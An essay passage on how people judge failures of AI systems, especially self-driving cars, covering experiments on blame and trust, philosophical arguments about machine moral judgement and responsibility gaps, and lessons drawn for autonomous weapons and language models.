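Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people project human difficulty onto AI, meaning they assume a task is as easy or hard for the machine as it is for a person. This can mislead them, because a machine's failure at something people find easy then looks like a sign of very low ability.

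For a human, that inference is sound. Suppose someone is equally likely to be good or poor at arithmetic. Good students fail an easy question 1% of the time and poor students 20% of the time, so a single failure raises the chance that this student is poor from 50% to

20 ÷ (20 + 1) ≈ 95%.

Suppose a student is equally likely to be good or poor, and failing an easy question raises the chance that the student is poor to 95%. Failing a hard question, which good students fail 40% of the time and poor students 70%, raises it only to 64%. Now suppose a machine is also equally likely to be good or poor, but its failures are unrelated to what people find hard. A good machine fails 20% of both easy and hard questions, and a poor one fails 40%. A failure on either kind of question then raises the chance that the machine is poor to 67%. Someone who applies the human figures after the machine fails an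 easy question will be 95% sure that it is poor, when they should be 67% sure.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested how people generalise from a machine's errors, using 414 school mathematics questions. ChatGPT 3.5, now long outdated, got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each question. Even so, the 911 participants who predicted its answers expected it to do worse on questions that people find hard. Difficulty affected their predictions about half as much as it affected those of 222 others who predicted a human's answers. Seeing ChatGPT fail an easy question also lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one.

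In a field experiment, about 900 current or expecting parents saw real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children, had given a useless answer. Some answers were close to the subject, as when a parent asks which car seat to buy and is told where in the car to install one. Others were equally useless but less related to the question, such as advice on baby food. The less related answers reduced trust 75% more, and 39% of the parents who saw them then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other parents. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use it, so the difference in use is based on about 20 people.

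Projection can also produce too much trust. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose between an AI and a human for two sets of questions. The AI was better at the questions people find hard and worse at the ones they find easy. 34% of participants ended up using the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". A Tesla owner who watches Full Self-Driving handle a complicated junction could make the same mistake and conclude that it would never run a red light.

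The failures in Tempe and Austin look like mistakes at easy tasks, because nearly any attentive driver would recognise a woman pushing a bicycle or a school bus with its lights flashing. People who project human abilities onto such a car would conclude that it must be hopeless at driving in general, but Waymo's crash rates contradict this for its cars. The failure still matters in itself, because recognising a school bus is part of driving, however well the car does everything else.

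*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) examines the task most similar to a car's perception. In three experiments, people watched sequences of images in which an AI had to highlight everyone near a railway track, and then rated its performance. A miss lowered the rating by about 30 points even if the person was barely visible, and by about another 12 if a human would have spotted them easily. Most of the penalty was therefore for missing someone at all, which is a sensible standard for a train.

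### Who gets the blame

How much a failure counts against the machine also depends on whether people blame the machine for it. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup, and either could be a human or a machine.

If the main driver was driving correctly and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, people blamed the backup, whether human or machine. But when the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to correct it, as happened in Tempe, people blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first study of 786 people. A second study compared a machine driving alone with one that had a human backup. The machine made the same mistake in both cases, but its blame fell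 from about 76 points to 60 when a human shared the failure.

This is experimental support for the idea of a moral crumple zone, and other studies have similar findings. *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (Young, 2022) describes research in which drivers of partly automated cars received most of the blame for crashes that, the researchers argue, they could not reasonably have avoided. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai) found that people hold even the users of fully driverless cars responsible, because they expect users to foresee the possible consequences of using such a car.

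Awad and Levine's team worries that juries will therefore be too lenient with manufacturers. This is less certain because the effect was small. In the final study, which used realistic news articles and a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, participants gave the human only 2.6 points more blame than the machine. The Florida jury in *Benavides* put most of the responsibility on the driver, as expected from the experiments, but it also imposed punitive damages on Tesla.

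People tend to judge a machine that drives alone more harshly than a human driver. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues showed 206 people in Britain six traffic incidents, each in three versions ranging from a near miss to an injury. Half the participants believed the driver was an experienced human, and the other half a computer with "an impeccable safety record". In five of the six incidents, people blamed the computer more and trusted it less, although the events were identical.

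In the sixth, which involved a bus, the pattern sharply reversed. A follow-up experiment traced this to how easily a human driver could have seen the danger coming. People seem to see anticipation as a human skill, so they blame a human but not a machine for failing to anticipate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that blame depends on stereotypes of what machines and people can do, not on a uniformly higher standard for machines.

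This kind of forgiveness can be misplaced. Someone who thinks machines can't anticipate danger might be too quick to accept Waymo's defence of the Santa Monica collision, which relied on the car reacting faster than a human would. Engineers can program a car to slow down wherever children are likely to be, so a car's failure to do this may be a design fault.

### When the machine is the usual choice

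Most experiments compare a familiar human with an unfamiliar machine, so people may be reacting to the unfamiliarity. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, separated the effect of familiarity from the effect of being a machine. In their first study, 594 people read about a college that was reviewing how it selected applicants. They learned that one of the two, either human officers or an algorithm, had done the job for ten years, was the choice of 85% of the field, and was essential to the system. Then they read about a test in which the officer or the algorithm failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would later drop out. A second study, with 605 people, used a similar story about finding faulty loudspeakers. The table shows how many people still recommended whichever had made the mistakes.

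| Usual choice | Human erred, still recommended | Algorithm erred, still recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (college) | 55% | 11% |
| Algorithm (college) | 18% | 19% |
| Humans (loudspeakers) | 48% | 6% |
| Algorithm (loudspeakers) | 7% | 31% |

When the algorithm was the usual choice, the preference for the human disappeared in the first study and reversed in the second. People still rated an algorithm's mistakes as somewhat more serious than a human's, but the gap was less than half as large.

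The studies used hypothetical stories and weren't preregistered. Calling a method "usual" also gave people information that could justify keeping it, because replacing something essential is expensive and a method that most of the field uses probably works reasonably well. Even so, the results suggest that some of the hostility to driverless cars comes from their novelty. In cities where robotaxis become ordinary, people may grow more tolerant of their mistakes, even if the cars make just as many.

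### When one car's error counts against another

Generalising from one machine to another is sometimes correct. Suppose 5% of driving systems have a certain fault, and let s be the chance that two systems share the code or training that causes it. If one system turns out to have the fault, the chance that the other has it too is

s + (1 − s) × 0.05.

Two cars in one fleet that run the same version of the software have an s of 1, so if the first has the fault, the second certainly does too. If two companies developed their software separately but use some of the same methods and suppliers, s might be 0.1, which gives a 14.5% chance that the second company's car has the fault. That is nearly three times the starting figure, but the car still probably doesn't have the fault.

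The participants in Longoni and colleagues' studies mostly had to guess how similar the algorithms were, because the stories didn't say who had built each one. They guessed too high if, as the researchers believe, government agencies rarely use similar systems. But when they learned that the systems had little in common, they stopped treating algorithms differently from people, as a reasonable person should. The effect therefore looks more like a mistaken assumption than a fixed prejudice, and accurate information about which systems share software could correct it.

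The school bus violations in Austin were also evidence against Waymo's cars in Atlanta, because both cities' cars ran the same program. The software that discarded an object's history whenever it changed the object's label was Uber's own, so the Tempe crash is weak evidence that other companies' cars do the same. It is somewhat better evidence about pressures that every developer faces, such as the wish to avoid needless braking. A fault is also weaker evidence after a repair, even within one fleet, because the new version no longer contains the code that caused it.

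None of the transference experiments tested whether good news about one AI system raises people's trust in others. If people think AI systems are much alike, Waymo's low injury rate may lead them to trust a competitor that has never published its mileage. That inference would be as weak as blaming Waymo for Uber's crash in Tempe, and people who made it could end up riding in a more dangerous car.

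## Whether a driving failure is a failure of moral judgement

Someone who concludes from a crash that machines shouldn't make ethical choices usually assumes that the car made an ethical mistake. The logs aren't enough to establish that it did, because people who agree about everything the software detected and did can still disagree about whether its moral judgement failed, its perception failed, or the failure was the engineers' rather than the machine's.

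### Bad eyesight or bad values

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper on autonomous weapons by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, distinguishes three kinds of mistake. According to *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a critical essay on the paper, an empirical mistake is failing to detect a relevant fact, a moral mistake is failing to judge the facts rightly, and a practical mistake is failing to carry out a sound decision properly, for instance by reacting too late.

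This distinction suggests a defence of the car in Tempe:

1. A moral mistake is a mistake in weighing people's interests, given what one takes the facts to be.
2. The software did not recognise the woman as a person, so it never weighed her interests.
3. Its mistake was therefore empirical, and the crash shows nothing about its moral judgement.

A pharmacist who hands over the wrong drug because the supplier mislabelled the bottle has not undervalued the patient's life, because with the right label the pharmacist would have handed over the right drug. The same reasoning applies to the Cruise taxi in San Francisco, at least for the dragging. If its software had correctly located the impact at the front of the car, the taxi would have stopped and stayed where it was.

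The defence is weaker for Waymo's cars in Austin. Many of them detected the school bus and stopped, then moved off because the software prioritised getting out of the bus's way over waiting for children. Better detection of the bus would not have helped. So even if the defence works for Tempe, it doesn't cover every driving failure.

Calling the Tempe crash a failure of perception may not rule out a failure of moral judgement, because moral judgement includes noticing what matters. Philosophers who follow Aristotle have long held that a good person sees a situation differently, as well as drawing better conclusions about it. A driver who opens her door into a cyclist can't always excuse herself by saying that she didn't see him. The excuse is good if low sun blinded her, but it makes things worse if she didn't see him because she never looks for cyclists.

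A car doesn't care about anyone, so it can't be careless in quite this sense. But its software does have a setting that plays a similar role, which is how much evidence it needs before it acts. Let p be the chance that an object is a person about to enter the car's path, H the harm of hitting her, and B the harm of braking for nothing, including the risk that the car behind runs into this one. If braking would save her, it is worth doing when

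p × H > (1 − p) × B.

A car that brakes only when the probability that a person is in its path reaches 50% drives as if hitting a person were no worse than braking for nothing. Braking at 1% implies that hitting a person is 99 times as bad, and braking at 0.1% implies 999 times. The threshold implies a ratio even if the designers never thought about it.

The defence that a driving failure is only a failure of perception assumes that the facts are settled before the moral weighing starts, but a self-driving car always acts on probabilities. In Tempe, the car hardly slowed even though its software kept changing its classification of the woman, which was itself a reason for caution, so the failure wasn't only one of perception. The defence does hold when the sensors detect nothing to distinguish a person from an empty road, because then no reasonable threshold would have made the car brake.

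### Whether judgement can be written down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would reject this whole dispute, because they think a machine has no moral judgement to exercise well or badly. One of their two arguments concerns whether moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
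2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

To show that moral judgement cannot be codified, they draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a code of conduct is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. The rule against crossing a double yellow line is a small example. Most of the experts who gave a view on a car stuck behind a slow cyclist wanted it to break the rule. But it shouldn't do so just before the crest of a hill, unless perhaps a fallen tree blocks the lane and somebody has walked ahead to stop the traffic. There is no obvious point at which the list of exceptions would be complete.

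*Should we stop killer robots?* questions whether a machine needs such a list. Programmers can have a machine infer its own patterns from a large set of sample cases, without writing down a single moral principle. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* likewise objects that the argument relies on an outdated picture of AI. A program that learns chess by trial and error becomes sensitive to the safety of its king, though nobody has given it a rule about this. The essay also describes a proposal by Noah Goodall to train a network on recordings of crashes and near misses that people have scored for how morally acceptable each outcome was. (Such training can go badly, as it did for the Stony Brook program that never swerved left.)

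A defender could answer that a trained network is still a code, just a very long one made of numbers. But "codifiable" could then mean two things. If it means that people could state the principles of morality, machines don't need morality to be codifiable. If it means that some calculation could produce the right judgements, McDowell's cases don't rule that out, because they concern rules that a person could write and apply. At least one premise is therefore insecure under either meaning.

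Purves and colleagues also cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that no list of instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions. Driving is a difficult case for that claim. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that city traffic is full of unwritten rules and unexpected situations. For example, a driver has to read a police officer's hand signals and know when it is appropriate to go slightly over the speed limit. Waymo's cars handle such traffic with fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Calculation can evidently handle much that nobody has written down, but driving well in traffic does not prove moral judgement.

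### Acting for the right reasons

Suppose a machine always did exactly what a good person would do. Purves and colleagues would still object, because it would not be acting for the right reasons. In outline:

1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons at all.
3. Therefore it is wrong to let machines make these decisions, unless something outweighs the wrong.

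They support this with an imaginary soldier, a sociopath who is good at following orders. He kills only legitimate targets and never uses more force than the rules allow, but other people's suffering means nothing to him. They argue that if it is troubling to send such a man to war, it is just as troubling to send a machine.

The qualification about outweighing matters because a machine without moral judgement may make fewer mistakes than a person who has it. *Should we stop killer robots?* compares a hypothetical human soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, with a machine that has no moral judgement and picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, choosing the soldier because he acts for moral reasons would mean 15 more attacks on the wrong people. Purves and colleagues grant that this argument has some force.

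The demand that people act for good reasons looks even weaker when applied to driving. We might think less of a driver who stops for school buses only because she hates paying fines, but few people would want her licence taken away if she always stopped.

The argument nevertheless seems to apply to driverless cars, which also make choices that can kill. Purves and colleagues don't want to condemn the cars, and Dombrovszki describes two ways they try to distinguish them from autonomous weapons. First, people build the cars to make traffic safer, and killing is not part of what the cars normally do. Second, an autonomous weapon would make lethal decisions continually, while a car would make them only rarely.

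Dombrovszki doubts both distinctions. In a just war, enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so only the accidental killing of civilians should count against the weapon, which narrows the difference in frequency. Nobody has said how many lethal decisions would be too many. As for purpose, an army defending its country could also say it uses the weapon to protect innocent people.

The distinction based on frequency is also weak because it counts only dilemmas, which are rare, as a car's life-and-death decisions. A car sets a small risk of death each time it chooses how much room to leave a cyclist, and a fleet makes such choices all day. The machine's purpose is a better basis for distinguishing cars from weapons, because aiming to kill someone is morally different from exposing her to a risk as a side effect. That difference gives us a reason to demand more of weapons, but it doesn't explain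 why a car may decide without moral reasons, since a car, like a weapon, isn't moved by the life at stake.

Purves and colleagues partly accept this. They say they are "not ultimately concerned" if their argument rules out driverless cars too, and that perhaps no autonomous system could meet the standard for life-and-death decisions.

Kant's ethics may offer a better way to exempt self-driving cars. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) proposes holding them to what Kant called duties of right, or justice, and not to duties of virtue. For Kant, a person can fulfil a duty of right from any motive. The driver who hates fines does everything justice requires of her at the bus stop, and a car could do the same. But a machine that can satisfy justice without a motive on the road can presumably do so elsewhere, so this defence doesn't help anyone who wants to exempt only cars.

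In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Garry Young (2022) responds to the objection that machines can't act for the right reasons by arguing that they can't act for the wrong ones either. Real soldiers are likely to act for good reasons, but nobody can guarantee it, and some kill out of hatred. Young argues that a machine with no reasons is morally preferable to such troops, and that only ideal soldiers would be better in this respect. Even ideal soldiers might not be preferable if machines saved more lives.

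Whether a machine that acts for no reasons is better than people who act for mixed ones depends on how much the bad reasons count. If 95 people in 100 act for good reasons and five for bad ones, and we compare only motives, the machine is better only if a bad reason is more than 19 times as bad as a good reason is good. Someone might believe that about murderous hatred, but it is hard to believe about impatience at a crosswalk.

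People harmed by drivers' bad motives may not be much better off with software that has none. Software that has learned from prejudiced drivers to yield less readily to some pedestrians doesn't share the prejudice, but it keeps those pedestrians waiting at the kerb just as long.

### If outcomes are what matter

A pedestrian might reasonably not care why a car stopped, as long as it did. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, build a case for driverless cars on risk alone:

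1. People may risk their own lives, but they have at most a weak right to impose risks on others that travel doesn't require.
2. Once driverless cars endanger other people less than human drivers do, anyone who takes the wheel imposes a risk that the journey doesn't require.
3. Driving will then be wrong for the same reason that drunk driving is wrong now, and it should be illegal.

By the same reasoning, it is unethical to sell driverless cars before they reach that point. Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, also compare human driving to drunk driving. They add that the main reasons for compulsory vaccination would also support compulsory use of driverless cars.

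Judging by Waymo's injury rates, driverless cars may already endanger other people less than human drivers do on some streets. That doesn't mean people there should stop driving today, because most can't make most of their journeys in a driverless car. Sparrow and Howard themselves expect the law to begin with new cars, since owners keep their cars for about ten years and some are very attached to them.

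Sparrow and Howard also raise a fairness problem. A small group of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes, so a machine can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. If 90 careful drivers each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying through their own mistake, and 10 reckless drivers each have a 31 in 100,000 chance, the average risk is 4 in 100,000. Moving all 100 into driverless cars with a risk of 2 in 100,000 would halve the expected deaths but double the risk to each careful driver.

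A utilitarian would accept the trade. Someone closer to Kant might say that we can't sacrifice careful drivers' safety to protect reckless ones, and should wait until the cars are safer than most drivers, or even the best. Sparrow and Howard reply that waiting also leads to deaths, and to more of them. They expect the gap between average and excellent to close quickly in any case. The example also leaves out the other people reckless drivers kill, so the careful 90 would gain from having those drivers off the road.

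*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) gives a more exact account of when an unequal change in risk is fair. The paper is about weapons, but its example concerns 20 million people facing an unspecified danger.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Most gain, some lose | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
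| All gain, some more than others | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The policy with 11 deaths leads to fewer deaths than the equal reduction, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the sake of everyone else. Simpson and Müller think those people could reasonably object. Nobody has the same complaint about the policy with ten deaths, because it makes everyone safer than before. That policy would be unfair only if an equal reduction could also bring the total down to ten.

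By this standard, we should ask whether driverless cars leave anyone worse off, not only whether they reduce total harm. Waymo's figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists look like those of a policy that benefits everyone, though a smaller group could still have become worse off. Simpson and Müller also require the remaining risk to be as low as technically feasible. Whatever its overall record, Waymo probably failed to meet that requirement in Austin, because it could have kept its cars off the road at school times while its engineers looked for the fault.

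A count of deaths also leaves out what kind of mistake caused them. Suppose two fleets kill equally often, but one hits people who leap out from behind vans and the other hits children while driving past the stop arms of school buses. Many people would find the second fleet worse, because the children relied on a rule meant to protect them. That seems a good reason to choose the first fleet, but it is a much weaker reason to choose human drivers who kill more people, since somebody would have to justify that choice to the additional victims.

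Simpson and Müller's idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system ought to meet, helps separate these cases. Engineers design a bridge for certain loads and weather. If it falls under a load it should have carried, someone is to blame, but if it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is. For a drug, the tolerance level can be a rate of side effects. If an antimalarial is allowed to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, a single hallucinating patient doesn't show that anything is wrong.

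Some driving failures happen in conditions that designers should plan for, and others in emergencies where even a good car will sometimes fail. A woman walking steadily across a dry, lit road is an ordinary condition, so the Tempe crash alone showed that the software was not good enough. When a child runs out two metres ahead of a car, only the failure rate over many such events can show whether the car does well. The San Francisco crash began with something more like an emergency, but the car then dragged the pedestrian, which was a failure in conditions designers can plan for, because they can anticipate that a car will sometimes have just hit something.

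### If the makers decide

Müller, in a solo essay for AI4Europe (2021), thinks it is a confusion to look for ethics in the machine at all. He imagines a car that follows the rule "if H = 1 and M = 0, set B = 1", where H stands for a human on the road, M for movement and B for braking. Put into words, it sounds like an obligation to avoid hitting people. But a toaster follows a rule of the same form: if someone has pressed the button and the sensor is below its maximum, heat the coils. The toaster isn't trying to spare the toast. The argument runs:

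1. Only someone who can be responsible for a choice can make a moral mistake.
2. A car cannot be responsible for anything.
3. Therefore any moral mistake in its driving belongs to the people who made it or put it on the road.

*Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* also denies that cars have moral agency, and objects to the word "autonomous" as misleading.

This applies to the rules Uber's engineers wrote for emergencies, but it applies less well to trained software, such as the model behind the Cruise taxi's predictions.

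In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which a system adapts its own behaviour and nobody can fully predict what it will do. Robert Sparrow developed the idea in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whom we should try for the crime. The designers built it to learn, so they could neither foresee nor control what it did. The commander who sent it didn't order the crime, just as an officer doesn't order what a disobedient soldier does, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to fight with weapons if no one can be held responsible for the killings that result.

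The same puzzle arises for cars, where the manufacturer, the owner or the car itself might be responsible. Dombrovszki notes that philosophers treat the gap in responsibility as a reason to ban autonomous weapons, but as a problem to solve so that self-driving cars can go ahead.

Sparrow, writing with Howard, holds the engineering team ethically responsible for every crash its software has. This may not contradict his argument about a responsibility gap. As Simpson and Müller read him, the gap arises only when a machine has some ability to choose its own ends, and a robotaxi chooses neither its destination nor the weights in its planner.

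Simpson and Müller argue that even a cleverer machine would leave no gap in responsibility. Someone who lets a learner driver go out alone is negligent, even if the learner is nearly competent. They do accept a narrower gap in blame. If a company has met the proper tolerance level and its product still kills someone, the company may owe compensation without having done wrong.

Other critics close the responsibility gap by assigning responsibility to whoever is in charge. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether their weapons do harm. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a "blank check", in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A chief executive could sign one for a taxi fleet. This would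 give victims someone to hold to account, though the executive could accept blame for a crash without having caused it.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that the idea of a killer robot is incoherent because it requires a machine that really decides and yet isn't responsible for its decisions. Either the machine is a human institution in physical form, the product of many people's choices, or it is a real agent, with responsibilities and perhaps rights. An essay in The Gradient explores the second possibility, arguing that a future robot could be blameworthy if blame caused it to correct its own moral errors, a capacity the essay calls "machine guilt". Today's robotaxis lack this capacity. When Austin's officials blamed the cars for passing school buses, it was Waymo's engineers who responded.

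None of the crashes examined so far left an obvious gap in responsibility. In Tempe there were several people to hold responsible, and the problem was how the law chose among them. Prosecutors charged the operator and dropped the case against Uber, which Marta Bo sees as typical of a tendency to hold users responsible rather than programmers. Engineers could be held responsible even for Cruise's trained predictions, because they decided how far the taxi could rely on them. A true gap would require harmful behaviour that no reasonable amount of testing could have revealed.

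If the makers decide what a car does, a terrible choice by the car is no longer a reason to prefer human judgement to machine judgement, because the judgement was human. The comparison is then between people who decide in advance and people who decide on the spot. Engineers have time to think, test and ask for advice, but they can't see what a driver on the road could see, such as the woman with the bicycle.

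### One crash on every view

These views lead to quite different readings of the Tempe crash.

| View | What went wrong | What the crash is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| The car only failed to see | The software misidentified a person and her path | One program's perception and prediction |
| Noticing is part of judgement | The car barely slowed for something it couldn't identify | The weight its settings gave to a possible person |
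| Machines can't judge morally | A machine calculated badly | Nothing to do with moral judgement |
| Outcomes are what matter | A woman died whom a careful driver would probably have avoided | The program's safety record, as one death |
| The makers decide | Uber chose bad rules and tried them out on a public road | How Uber made decisions |

People most often get the middle row wrong. Purves and colleagues say that their claims, if correct, hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". If so, the Tempe crash can't support those claims, because they would be just as true if self-driving cars had a perfect record. Waymo's low injury rate can't refute them either, because Purves and colleagues can accept that a machine does what morality requires and still deny that it judges. Crash data are relevant to whether the benefits of using a machine outweigh their objection, but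 that is a question about outcomes. A critic who cites Tempe to show that machines lack moral judgement, but dismisses Waymo's record as mere calculation, is accepting only the evidence that supports their view.

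## The cases as arguments about weapons, medicine and AI systems

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a robotics professor and then a senior safety adviser at NHTSA, has made one of the most detailed attempts to draw general lessons from self-driving cars. She described five in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). In her slides, *Deploying AI*, she applies the same five to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker", which would include software that picks military targets or treats patients.

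### Cummings's five lessons

*Human errors in operation get replaced by human errors in coding.* Supporters of self-driving cars often cite a NHTSA figure that drivers cause 94% of crashes. Cummings points out that NHTSA called the driver's error only the last event in a chain. Removing the driver moves human error to the start of the chain, where a programmer's mistake can go unnoticed until a particular situation triggers it. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking fits this description. But the lesson is about where errors occur, not how many there are, and Waymo's injury record suggests that moving them from driving to coding can greatly reduce the harm they do.

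*Failure modes are hard to predict.* Cummings's main example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. She also wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. That isn't true of Waymo's cars, judging by IIHS's count.

*Probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgment under uncertainty.* In June 2022, a Cruise taxi began a left turn across oncoming traffic. It had chosen a workable path, but halfway through, it braked hard and stopped in the middle of the junction. It had predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to turn. The Prius carried straight on and hit the taxi, injuring people in both cars. Cummings's slides quote a defence of the taxi, which says that it weighed two risks and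 "chose the one with the least potential for a serious collision".

Cummings concludes that such software lacks judgement, but the crash may only show that its estimate was bad. Suppose the Prius was travelling at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) and the turn had a radius of 15 metres. Turning would have required a sideways acceleration of

17.9² ÷ 15 ≈ 21 m/s²,

which is more than twice what ordinary tyres can manage. A program that checked this would have given the turn a probability close to zero and kept going. Cummings could reply that there will always be another check that nobody thought to add. That is a good reply, but it predicts frequent failures in unfamiliar situations, and only a record of such situations could confirm it.

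*Maintaining AI is just as important as creating AI.* In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected lidar data that gave the right position. Cummings uses the crash to introduce model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes or a fleet moves to a city with different buses. Articulated buses were not new in 2023, so the crash looks more like the result of an original flaw in the software than of drift.

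The school bus violations in Austin also support Cummings's concern about upkeep, because a software update caused many of them. In a 2021 Carnegie Council podcast, she had already objected to companies uploading untested pedestrian-detection software and letting the public test it.

*AI has system-level implications.* A car that stops when its software can't handle a situation may be safe by itself, but several such cars can block a street. Cummings describes a driver who got stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their operations centre. This lesson has held up best, since Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut two years after she published it.

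Cummings doesn't want to ban self-driving cars, and she calls it irresponsible to demand a ban or even a pause on AI. She wants regulators to decide where and when each system may operate and to issue permits on that basis.

### From cars to chatbots

Cummings extends the lessons to chatbots by arguing that self-driving software works on the same principles as a large language model. The car's software predicts the next steering input, the language model predicts the next word, and both perform poorly when conditions differ from their training data.

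The similarity was only partial when she wrote. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had studied civilian robots for lessons about weapons, and its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) noted that self-driving cars generally used hand-written rules for decisions and machine learning for interpreting images. Engineers wrote Uber's braking rule, so it is poor evidence about language models. A misread image is more relevant because language models also use machine learning, but a shared method is only a reason to look for the same fault.

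Some of her 2023 claims about language models are also out of date. She wrote that they couldn't cope with missing information, couldn't tell whether their own estimates were good enough, and couldn't learn of anything new until it appeared often in their training data. Many models can now look up facts newer than their training data while they work. Models have also solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts, which is hard to explain if they can handle only what they have seen before.

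Her worry about self-assessment has held up better. In 2026 tests by Mayne and colleagues, models' explanations of their answers to driving dilemmas did little to help predict what the models would choose next.

### Driving failures as a case against autonomous weapons

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Existing examples include mines and anti-missile guns. Apart from mines, armies generally use these weapons against military objects, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time.

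Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, observe that people tend to expect benefits from taking the human out of a car, but fear that taking the human out of a weapon means losing control over life and death.

Cummings argues directly from self-driving cars to weapons in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (*Technology and Society*, 2019). She shows that an image-recognition program that can identify a school bus, a scooter or a fire engine in its normal position fails when the vehicle is in an unusual position. A bus lying on its side is rare on the road but typical of a battlefield, so the same flaw would do more damage in war. The program is now old, and driverless cars have since built up a good record on ordinary streets, but a good average there doesn't show that they handle unusual scenes well.

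Cummings limits her conclusion to moving or unexpected targets. A Tomahawk cruise missile can hit a well-mapped building more accurately than a pilot can, and it isn't affected by the stress of being shot at. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The error was in the coordinates people had supplied, so a more accurate bomb would still have hit the embassy.

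People also do badly with moving targets. In 1994, American fighter pilots over Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. Cummings therefore proposes certification instead of a ban. To be certified, an autonomous weapon for moving targets would have to perform significantly better than people in similar circumstances, and she thinks armies would be obliged to use one that did. In the 2021 podcast, she said she did not expect any weapon to meet that standard in her lifetime.

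Lewis (2018), at the research organisation CNA, uses self-driving cars to warn that a weapon could comply with the laws of war and still kill civilians whose deaths a more careful design would have prevented. He cites a study in which early self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary vehicles but were never at fault. The cars followed the rules of the road but didn't anticipate other people's bad driving.

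The crash figure is out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A car can drive past a school within the speed limit and still be going too fast to stop for a child who runs out from behind a parked SUV.

Lewis doesn't think having a person pull the trigger is enough. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. The full report, CNA (2018), adds that drone strikes there were ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause a civilian casualty incident, even though drones have high-resolution cameras and precise weapons. It attributes this partly to a complicated chain of command and to the drones' reputation for precision, which had led forces to adopt inadequate targeting procedures. The Austin case was similar in that the car stopped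 correctly but the service around it failed.

Lewis recommends a "crawl-walk-run" approach, in which militaries first use autonomous weapons where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as underwater, and learn from that before moving to harder settings. Robotaxi companies also started with easier streets. This limits the harm from early mistakes, but success at an easy stage is weak evidence about the next one, which may require untested abilities. For example, intercepting 1,000 missiles at sea wouldn't show that a system can distinguish a fighter from a farmer.

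### Driving as a case for autonomous weapons

The US government has also used cars to argue the other way. Its paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), said that AI could save lives by reducing car accidents and improving medical diagnosis, and that its potential to save lives in war deserved similar attention. The paper urged states not to ban or stigmatise the technology.

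The paper's military examples mostly concern accuracy. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam over seven years, then destroyed it with a handful of laser-guided bombs. People had chosen the bridge, so the example shows that machines can help hit a target but not that they can select one.

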